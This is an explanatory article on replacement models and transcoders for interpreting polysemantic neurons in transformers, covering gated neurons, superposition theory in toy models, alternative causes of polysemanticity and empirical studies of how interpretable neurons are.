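# Replacement models for interpreting polysemantic neurons in transformers

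## Neurons, concepts and substitutes

A replacement model is a substitute for part of a trained neural network, built by researchers because the original is hard to interpret. Here, the network is a transformer, the architecture behind current large language models. A transformer contains at least hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons. Many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so explaining the network one neuron at a time tends to fail. The replacement model replaces these neurons with a larger set of units. Only a few are active at a time, and each should ideally have one purpose. Researchers trace how the replacement model arrives at an answer and infer from this how the original did.

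One motive for tracing a model's computation is oversight, since a trustworthy trace could expose reasoning steps that the model never puts into words. Researchers now disagree about whether this tracing requires a replacement model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the original neurons work about as well. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of the units learned by the replacement are close copies of single neurons.

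### One token through one block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The model passes the stream through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues write the effect of block $i$ as a sum:

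$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, $a$ is the output of the block's attention layer and $m$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer.

In the text "The capital of France is", the stream at the last token initially holds little more than the word "is". The attention layer brings in information from earlier positions, and is the only part of the block where positions exchange information. After a few blocks, the vector at "is" may carry something about France and something about capitals. The MLP layer then passes that vector through a layer of neurons, without using any other position, and adds the result back to the stream, which might make "Paris" more likely. Because both layers only add to the stream, a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. After the last block, the model converts the stream into a score for every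 token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The replacement models in this literature mostly replace the MLP layers and leave attention unchanged, so the relevant neurons are the ones in those layers.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and 458,752 in total. In the older and simpler design, each neuron has a vector of reading weights and a vector of output weights, both the same length as the residual stream. The neuron multiplies the stream by its reading weights entry by entry and sums the products. The sum is large when the stream points in roughly the same direction as the reading weights. A function called ReLU keeps the sum if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies the output weights by this activation and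 adds them to the stream.

The arithmetic guarantees only that the neuron reads one direction and writes another. Whether either direction means anything to a person is an empirical question. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes neurons as detecting one concept and writing another for intuition, but points out that its analysis doesn't depend on this description.

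Most current models use a different design. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely superseded the plain ones, and the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models all use the most common variety. A gated neuron has two vectors of reading weights, usually named "gate" and "up", and its activation is a product:

$$\text{activation} = \sigma(\text{gate} \cdot x) \times (\text{up} \cdot x)$$

In this formula $x$ is the residual stream after rescaling, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The output of $\sigma$ is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. For example, if gate · x is 4, the version of $\sigma$ that Llama uses gives about 3.9. The activation is then about 11.8 if up · x is 3 and about −11.8 if up · x is −3. If gate · x is −4 instead, the activation stays within about 0.2 of zero for both of these values of up ·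 x.

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can have large positive or negative activations. A positive activation adds the output weights to the stream and a negative one subtracts them. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with an imagined neuron whose gate weights detect that a verb should come next, and whose up weights and output weights both lie along the direction for the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron pushes the stream further towards "review" if it already leans that way, and further away if it leans away.

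The two signs also have different triggers. When the gate is well above zero, $\sigma$ hardly changes its input, so the activation is close to a plain product of two numbers, $g = \text{gate} \cdot x$ and $u = \text{up} \cdot x$. A product can be rewritten as a difference of squares:

$$g u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

The first square is large when the stream points along the vector gate + up, and the second when it points along gate − up. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same two directions from the neuron's gradient, though they write the second with its sign reversed, as up − gate. In the models they surveyed, the gate and up weights are almost at right angles. If the two also have similar lengths, the two reading directions are almost at right angles as well, so knowing what triggers a positive activation gives almost no information about what triggers a negative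 one. Strong positive and strong negative activations turned out to be about equally common.

For these reasons it makes sense to count each sign of a neuron as a separate unit, called a pole. Each pole has its own reading direction and writes in the opposite direction to the other. A layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 poles. Someone who pools the two signs will find two unrelated sets of texts for one neuron and may conclude that the neuron has no clear meaning, even though each pole has one.

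Two poles are still a simplification, because $\sigma$ returns a slightly negative value for slightly negative inputs. This flips the sign of the product, so a weak positive activation can arise in two different ways. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this negative region of $\sigma$ is not negligible.

### Why several meanings are a problem

A concept here is a property of the input or of the intended output that the network might represent, such as French text, a plural subject, or a closing bracket that is due soon. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. Neuron 7,312 in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B looks monosemantic, at least when strongly active. Every example that Shabalin and Piotrowski print contains "apology", "apologies" or "apologize", and the neuron's output weights promote the same family of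 words. A neuron that fired on both the names of months and closing brackets in computer code would be polysemantic.

If the text is a diary, the neuron is presumably active because of a month, so its multiple meanings cause little apparent trouble on a single text. They become a problem when we try to explain how the network reached its answer. Such an explanation is a chain of claims of the form "this unit became active, and that made the next one active", and the links are weights between units. Our imagined neuron writes the same vector to the stream whether a month or a bracket activated it. A strong weight from it to some later neuron might therefore exist because of dates or because of code, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. If every neuron has three meanings, a chain of four neurons has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible readings.

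Polysemanticity also makes experiments harder to interpret. If a neuron responds to both dates and brackets, silencing it to test its role in handling dates also disrupts the network's processing of brackets. A concept such as a month can also be spread over a dozen neurons, as expected if the network stores more concepts than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Silencing one of those neurons may then change very little, even if the concept was essential to the answer.

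### The substitute and its measures

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define a replacement model as the original network with learned units in place of its MLP neurons. The units belong to transcoders, wide networks trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input while keeping few units active. Everything else, including attention, runs as before. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, their largest replacement model had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Gated neurons, by contrast, hardly ever have activations of exactly zero, and nearly all of them contribute something to every token. The replacement model therefore has far more units in total but far fewer to examine on any one token. Researchers call the learned units features, but many papers also use that word for the concepts the units should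 capture, which makes it easy to assume that each unit has found a concept. It is safer to use "feature" for the unit and "concept" for what it may or may not represent.

Four measures come up throughout this literature, and small examples are enough to fix them:

- L0 is the average number of features active per token, so if three tokens activate 3, 4 and 8 features, L0 is 5.
- Reconstruction error is the share of an activation's variance that the substitute fails to reproduce: if the true output of a layer departs from its average by (3, 4) and the substitute's by (3, 3), the error is 1/25, or 4%.
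- KL divergence expresses how far the substitute's next-token probabilities lie from the original's, with zero for a perfect match; if the original gives two candidate tokens 80% and 20% and the substitute gives them 60% and 40%, it is about 0.09.
- Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, running from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite), with 0.71 for the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1).

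The Haiku substitute had a reconstruction error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235. The largest substitute that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5% at an L0 of 88.

Reconstruction error and KL divergence are easy to confuse, since both measure how good the imitation is. Reconstruction error compares one layer's output with the original layer's output, while KL divergence compares final predictions after the whole substitute has run. A mistake in a direction that has no effect on later layers raises the error without changing the predictions, while a small mistake in a sensitive direction can change the predictions and barely raise the error. Shabalin and Piotrowski found mismatches between the two measures in practice. They give more weight to the divergence because, in their view, a replacement model should be able to account for behaviour on its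 own.

### Readable units, matching outputs, matching steps

We can't tell from these numbers whether an explanation drawn from the substitute is true of the original. Ameisen and colleagues separate three properties that a good explanation needs. Interpretability is whether a person can tell what each unit responds to. Sufficiency is whether the substitute produces the same outputs as the original. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether it produces them by the same internal steps. These properties are independent. For example, the original network used as its own substitute is perfectly sufficient and faithful, but not interpretable.

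Two programs can produce the same output through different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses the standard example of sorting algorithms. To put a list in ascending order, selection sort finds the smallest number, swaps it into first place, and then does the same for the remaining places. Insertion sort works from the left and inserts each new number into its proper position among those already sorted. Given 3, 2, 1, both return 1, 2, 3, but after one pass the list is 1, 2, 3 under selection sort and 2, 3, 1 under insertion sort.

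On the list 3, 1, 2, the two programs' intermediate results match too, since both hold 1, 3, 2 after one pass and 1, 2, 3 after two. Changing an intermediate result reveals the difference. If we pause both after the first pass and replace the leading 1 with a 9, each holds 9, 3, 2. Selection sort no longer changes the first position, so it sorts the rest and returns 9, 2, 3. Insertion sort moves the 2 ahead of the larger numbers to its left and returns 2, 9, 3. Researchers test mechanistic faithfulness on the same principle, by perturbing the original network and the substitute in corresponding ways and comparing what happens downstream.

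There is a fair reply on behalf of transcoders. They have to match the original after every layer, not just at the end, and two sorting programs that held the same list after every pass, on every possible input, would have to be very nearly the same program. Olah accepts that this limits how far a substitute can stray. But training checks the match only on the inputs in the training data, and it also rewards having few active features, and he shows that this leaves room for a different mechanism even within a single layer. His original network computes absolute values, one coordinate at a time, with two ReLU neurons each:

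$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that fired on that input and produced the whole output by itself, so one feature was active instead of three. The output is correct and the feature is easy to describe, but the original network has no unit for that input. Olah presents the note as preliminary. It shows that such features can arise, but not how common they are in transcoders for real language models.

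The problem is newer than the use of learned features. Earlier work relied mostly on sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features but don't model how the network computed them. Olah argues that such a description, if readable and accurate, may be unhelpful but won't mislead. A transcoder replaces the computation itself, so it can misrepresent how the network works. The cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues used leaves more room for error, because one feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of many later layers and so replace work that the original does in several stages. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network of true-or-false logic whose real circuit is known, where the substitute matches the network's behaviour but replaces a chain of several steps with a sum of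 single steps.

The difference matters when someone wants to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, because two mechanisms that agree on ordinary text can give different results there. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even zero reconstruction error on the training data would not rule this out, so they check the mechanisms they find by perturbing the original model.

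## Theory: why a network might give one neuron several meanings

A replacement model with far more units than the original network has neurons makes most sense if the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network does this by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the main theoretical case in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they trained networks small enough for a person to inspect every weight. Other causes can also give a neuron several meanings, and a wider replacement model would be the wrong remedy for some of them.

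### Storing more concepts than dimensions

An n-dimensional space can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If every concept has such a direction, a neuron that reads one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept. This unwanted input is called interference.

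The toy model of Elhage and colleagues tests when training accepts interference in exchange for storing more concepts. Its input $x$ is a list of concept strengths. Each strength is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then tries to rebuild it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction assigned to one concept. Multiplying by $W^\top$ reads the concepts back, by taking the dot product of each direction with $h$. The bias $b$ shifts each result up or down before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes a weighted squared error:

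$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The weight $I_i$ is the importance of concept $i$, and stands in for how much a real network would gain from representing it.

With five concepts of differing importance and two dimensions, what the network learns depends on how often the concepts are active. When they are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each concept is zero 80% of the time, it stores four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network stores only as many concepts as it has dimensions, however rarely they are active.

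The loss explains the difference. In the linear version it behaves roughly like a sum of two terms:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term falls as the network represents more concepts, and the second rises as their directions overlap. For a linear network the second term always outweighs the gain from an extra concept. With the ReLU, if a single concept $i$ is active at full strength, the second term becomes

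$$\sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

Negative overlaps now cost nothing, and a negative bias can make small positive overlaps free as well.

### The pentagon

Five concepts, numbered 1 to 5 around a circle, can be represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72° apart. If only concept 1 is active, at full strength, its readout is 1. The readouts of its neighbours, 2 and 5, are cos 72° = 0.309, and those of concepts 3 and 4 are cos 144° = −0.809, which the ReLU turns into zero. A bias of −0.309 brings the neighbours to zero too, but it also lowers concept 1's readout to 0.691. Lengthening the arrows to about 1.2 and changing the bias to −0.447 restores concept 1's readout to 1 and keeps the others at 0.

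If concepts 1 and 3 are active together, again with arrows of length 1, they mostly cancel because they are 144° apart, and each has a reading of 1 − 0.809 = 0.191. Concept 2 is absent, but it lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, for a total of 0.618. After the bias of −0.309, concepts 1 and 3 are at zero and concept 2 is at 0.309, so the output shows only the absent concept. If neighbouring concepts 1 and 2 are active together instead, each has a reading of 1.309 before the bias and exactly 1 after it, and the others stay at zero. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours, so the network represents half of the pairs correctly.

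How much the bad pairs matter depends on how often they occur. Suppose each concept is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. When one concept is active, the chance that at least one of the other four is also active is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. If each concept is active 30% of the time, that chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

The network could instead store two concepts perfectly and always output the average value for the other three. Suppose all five concepts are equally important and each is either off or fully on. If each is on for 1% of inputs, this alternative has an expected squared error of 0.030 per input, compared with 0.0013 for the pentagon with the longer arrows. At 30%, the alternative has the lower error, 0.63 compared with 0.73.

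*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a simpler model, with a quadratic loss, that gives an exact condition for sharing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that sharing can help in this model only if a concept's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high when most of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. A concept that is either on or off meets the condition if it is active less than about 21% of the time or more than about 79%. The exact threshold is specific to this model, but rarity favours sharing in both models.

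In the simplest opposite-direction pair, the network stores two concepts in one dimension as $h = x_1 - x_2$. A positive value means concept 1 and a negative value means concept 2. If both are equally active, they cancel and the network recovers neither. A gated neuron could carry two concepts in the same way, one for each sign of its activation.

Elhage and colleagues also found that concepts that never occur together tend to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions along it, while concepts that always occur together get directions at right angles if there is room. If real networks behave like this, a shared neuron should combine things from unrelated contexts, like the image-model neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

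### From directions to neurons

If we rotate all the concept directions in the toy model together, the outputs stay the same, because $(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top W$ for any rotation $O$. The pentagon's orientation is therefore arbitrary, and so is what its first coordinate responds to, so the toy model doesn't yet explain polysemantic neurons. The residual stream has no preferred axes either. An MLP layer does, because its activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with neurons during training. A model of polysemantic neurons has to show that several concepts can still end up sharing a neuron despite this pressure.

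Elhage and colleagues added the incentive by putting a ReLU on the hidden layer too:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

They gave this network ten concepts of decreasing importance and five neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss, because networks this small are hard to train well.

| How often each concept is active | Neurons with one concept | Shared neurons |
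|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 neurons for 3 concepts |
| 15% | 2 | 3 neurons for 5 concepts |
| 12% | 1 | 4 neurons for 6 concepts |
| 5% to 8% | none | 5 neurons for 8 concepts |
| 4% or less | none | a pair of neurons for each concept |

Five neurons form ten pairs, so in the last row every concept can have its own pair, and each neuron belongs to four pairs. A recording of one neuron in this network would show it responding to four unrelated inputs, although nothing went wrong in training. The middle rows contain both clean and shared neurons, so finding some clean neurons in a real network is not evidence against superposition.

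Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in the experiment. The task is only to copy the input, so the hidden ReLU is of no use. If the hidden layer had a bias, training would push every neuron into the positive range, where a ReLU changes nothing. They therefore turned to a task that needs the ReLU, computing absolute values. With two neurons per input, the network builds the same pairs as in Olah's later example, but with fewer neurons and rare inputs, it shares neurons between inputs. Shi and colleagues describe one of the resulting patterns, in which an input wrongly excites an unrelated output, a second neuron inhibits that output, and the output's ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero.

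Computing in superposition takes more dimensions than storing does. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about logical ANDs, which are outputs that should be on only when two given inputs are both on. If few outputs are on at a time, the number of dimensions needed to store $d'$ of them grows only with the logarithm of $d'$. But to be able to compute any task from a certain family of ANDs, a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width of at least about $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$. This still allows many more outputs than neurons, but far fewer than exponentially many.

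It is less clear that training finds such solutions, and the same survey covers a dispute about this. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had also mixed a little of each input into the other targets. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean task and found that, under squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the others. Inputs shared neurons only when the loss raised errors to a higher power, which penalizes large errors more heavily. With the fourth power, each neuron handled 10 to 12 inputs. Language models are trained on neither loss, so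 it's hard to say which result should carry over to them.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Every neuron in a layer can be polysemantic even when the directions that represent concepts don't overlap. For example, two neurons might store two concepts along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so a 45° rotation gives each concept its own axis without losing information. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions, which must overlap but still be readable, rather than by how neurons respond. If a rotation were always enough to separate the concepts, a replacement model would need no more units than the layer has neurons.

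Training may leave concepts rotated relative to the neurons' own axes even though the activation function favours those axes. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on rival explanations, gives several possible reasons. Training may settle on a good but suboptimal solution that happens to mix concepts, which the essay considers one of the likeliest alternatives to superposition. Or the task itself may call for mixing. For example, a layer of ReLU neurons can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating $(x+y)^2$ and $(x-y)^2$ and taking the difference, the same identity that produced the two poles of a gated neuron. Someone who varies x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both. Whether those neurons are polysemantic depends on whether we count x and y as the concepts, or x + y and x − y.

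Concepts may not be directions at all. If they were, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant should make every concept stronger or weaker without changing which concepts are present. The essay cites an experiment on an image classifier in which this rescaling changed the label from "cougar" to "fire screen". The result is suggestive, but later layers are nonlinear, so a change of label doesn't settle how the rescaled layer stores concepts. The essay also notes that methods that treat concepts as directions work well in practice, and that any non-linear codes may account for only a small part of a network's behaviour.

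A more extreme possibility is a compositional code without separate concepts. Ten neurons that are each on or off can label 1,024 memorized items, as binary digits do. Each neuron is then on for 512 items, and a list of its meanings would not help. A dictionary with few active units would need one unit for each item, and it would describe the memorized items but not the code. Known constructions of this kind need weights too extreme for ordinary training to produce, though something similar might appear in a network that has to memorize a lot of patternless data.

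Noise during training may also give neurons several meanings. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) includes the hypothesis that random disturbances, such as dropout (switching off random neurons), encourage a network to spread each concept over several neurons as a safeguard. Some neurons would then hold parts of several concepts as a by-product.

The best-developed rival explanation is that neurons can become polysemantic by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) argues that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every concept. Before training, all weights are random, so each concept happens to be slightly more correlated with one neuron than with the rest. Training strengthens that link. If there is also pressure to keep activations sparse, larger weights grow while smaller ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents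 the whole concept. Two concepts that start out most correlated with the same neuron may both end up there.

Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often this should happen. With $n$ concepts and $m$ neurons, two given concepts have the same favourite neuron with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of concepts, so about $n^2/2m$ pairs collide. If the two weights have the same sign, the concepts interfere and at least one of them is pushed off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the output ReLU prevents interference and both concepts stay. This leaves about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 concepts and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula, which gives 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest network and 4 in the largest, where there are 16 neurons per concept. Eliminating them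 by adding neurons would take roughly $n^2$ neurons.

The toy model behind these figures never activates two concepts at once, so two concepts can share a neuron with opposite signs without harm. A commenter on the report predicted that far fewer neurons would be polysemantic if concepts sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that the result depends on this assumption, but defended the assumption as fairly realistic because most unrelated concepts rarely occur together. They also acknowledged that the penalty they used to make activations sparse is uncommon in practice. Each shared neuron in the model represents one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Counting these two sides separately would make all of them monosemantic without a larger dictionary.

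*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) supports a similar conclusion. When its networks began training with a negative bias, a large share of their neurons became monosemantic without any increase in loss, even when there were fewer neurons than concepts. The polysemanticity of a trained network may therefore partly reflect how training started rather than what the task requires.

These causes can coexist. According to the essay on rival explanations, superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real networks. By its own account, the essay has no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model.

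### Concepts spread over several layers

Neurons that share a concept can also be in different layers, because every MLP layer adds its output to the same residual stream. This is called cross-layer superposition. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 responds to months and closing brackets, and one in layer 11 responds to months and dog breeds. Each adds half a unit along a direction that later layers read as "month". The total is 1 when the token is a month but only 0.5 when it is a bracket or a dog breed, so a later neuron with a bias of −0.5 activates only for months. Together the two neurons represent months cleanly, though neither does so alone.

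A substitute trained on one layer at a time handles this case badly. The layer 10 substitute is trained on a contribution to "month" that also occurs for brackets, and the layer 11 substitute on one that also occurs for dogs. Each can learn a separate unit for months, but then the concept appears twice, and a trace of the network's reasoning shows two steps instead of one. Cross-layer transcoders address this by letting one unit write to the outputs of several layers.

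The remedy assumes that the two neurons work in parallel. If layer 10's output activated the layer 11 neuron, the computation had two steps, and merging them hides one, as in the true-or-false toy network. To distinguish the two cases, researchers could silence the layer 10 neuron and check whether the layer 11 neuron still responds.

### What toy networks can establish

The toy experiments show that training can pack more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions or neurons, and that under some conditions this works better than any arrangement in which concepts don't share them. This wasn't obvious before 2022. The conditions are that concepts are rare, outnumber the neurons and differ in importance. They seem plausible for language, where most tokens have nothing to do with any particular person, place or programming error.

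It is uncertain whether language models meet these conditions in the relevant sense, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They built the inputs to their toy networks from a fixed list of independent concepts, but nobody has such a list for English text. Their preferred working definition of a concept is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, which they acknowledge is slightly circular.

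Trained models provide some indirect evidence. Squared overlaps between random directions average 1/m in a space of m dimensions. Liu and colleagues (2025) used this in a toy model to predict that the loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as networks get wider. In open language models they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues caution that this analysis treats tokens as the concepts and examines the final layer that scores them, so it does not establish what causes the trend in the network as a whole. It also gives little information about MLP neurons.

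To demonstrate superposition directly, researchers would have to recover more concepts from a layer than it has neurons, then show that later layers use those concepts. Cataloguing polysemantic neurons isn't enough, because rotation or an accident of initialization would also produce them. Showing that a concept can be read from the activations isn't enough either, because Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that suitably random, untrained MLP layers make the AND of every pair of inputs approximately readable.

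## Observation: what neurons respond to when people and models inspect them

Researchers can't learn from toy networks how many neurons in a language model carry several unrelated meanings, so they have to inspect the model's neurons. Their estimates differ widely. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found good descriptions for only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. In October 2026, the researcher who had started that project estimated that about 90% of the neuron poles in a newer model have one main job. Better tools probably account for some of the difference, but the two figures also measure different things.

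### How to inspect a neuron

Inspection usually takes three steps. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and collect the passages where it is highest. A person or another language model reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "forms of the word 'apology'". Then the researchers test the description on new passages. Without this test, the description is weak evidence, because a reader can nearly always find a theme in 20 passages.

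The easiest test of a neuron's description checks whether a reader who has only the description can tell passages that activate the neuron from passages that don't. Simulation is stricter, because the reader has to guess the neuron's activation on every token. Researchers can also write new text that fits the description and see whether it activates the neuron.

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of those it responds to. Suppose a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus and a researcher looks at the top 20. If its activation reaches 10 on the names of months but never exceeds 6 on closing brackets, all 20 examples will probably be months, even if brackets make up most of the 10,000.

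Including a neuron's weaker activations often broadens the description of what it responds to. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), gives the example of a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. Researchers have to choose how far down to look, and whether to measure that by activation value or by rank. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and only 10 of its 1,000 activations exceed 5. A cut-off at half the maximum leaves 10 cases to explain, while a cut-off at the median leaves 500. Cammarata is wary of using one standard cut-off for all neurons and prefers to rely on each neuron's own range.

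The Titanic neuron was also active in passages that seemed unrelated to ships. In many of them, the next word was "boat". Cammarata's tool had missed this because it used only the text before the token as context.

Some neurons make sense only if we look at their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of a Llama 3.1 8B model. It is active when the answer to a question is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of its triggers doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only for its negative activations, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output weights from the residual stream.

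The choice of corpus limits what these inspections can show. A neuron that responds to legal Latin would look inactive, or seem to be about something else, in a corpus of computer code. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons, citing work from 2021 in which a neuron's explanation changed with the dataset.

### The evidence for tangled neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* (2020) that it "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). Nobody could think of a reason to group cats with cars, so the neuron became the standard example of arbitrary mixing.

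*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car-detecting neuron appeared to feed into a set of neurons for dogs. The researchers inferred that the network was storing information about cars across the dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. The circuit was the first published example of what they called superposition. Cammarata, who found it with Olah in 2019, says it is the only such circuit he has ever seen.

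In language models, the early results looked worse. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the inspection of GPT-2 XL's neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only this description and further passages, GPT-4 then guessed the neuron's activation on each token. The score was essentially the correlation between the guessed and real activations, so a perfect match scored 1 and useless guesses scored about 0. By the project's most generous measure, about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%) passed.

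In the same year, a rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model by hand for *Towards Monosemanticity*. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. One neuron in this model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction, starting from a concept and looking for neurons that responded to it. Their method, sparse probing, takes texts with and without some property, such as being in French, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using the activations of only k neurons. If the classifier works with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to distinguish the texts. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.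 In early layers, they found many properties spread over combinations of neurons that also responded to other things. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a broad property of the context. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, though the pattern varied.

These results contradicted the idea that all neurons are too mixed to interpret, but a successful probe doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic. Suppose a neuron fires on every French passage and on 1% of all others. In a test set that is half French, it classifies 99.5% of passages correctly. But if French makes up 1% of ordinary text, about half of the passages that activate the neuron are not French.

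### Cammarata's new reading

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay that disowns much of the evidence he helped produce. He presents it as an informal working hypothesis. He looked again at the pictures for the cat-and-car neuron, asked what single thing they might have in common, and saw a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle.

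The idea also explained the neuron's response to other images. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains activate it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames, and reports that rounded shapes lower the activation. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or shape shared by different kinds of object. He advises trying to describe a puzzling neuron without listing kinds of things.

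He also rejects the old interpretation of the car circuit. The dog neurons could store the car only if some later neuron read that combination, and he reports that none does.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining the network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data. He judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differ in size by a factor of up to 300. The small versions had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several neurons for specific kinds. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, since the small versions should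 then have been full of arbitrary mixtures.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that superposition explains that network's messy last layer. But it comes from one family of image classifiers and relies on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

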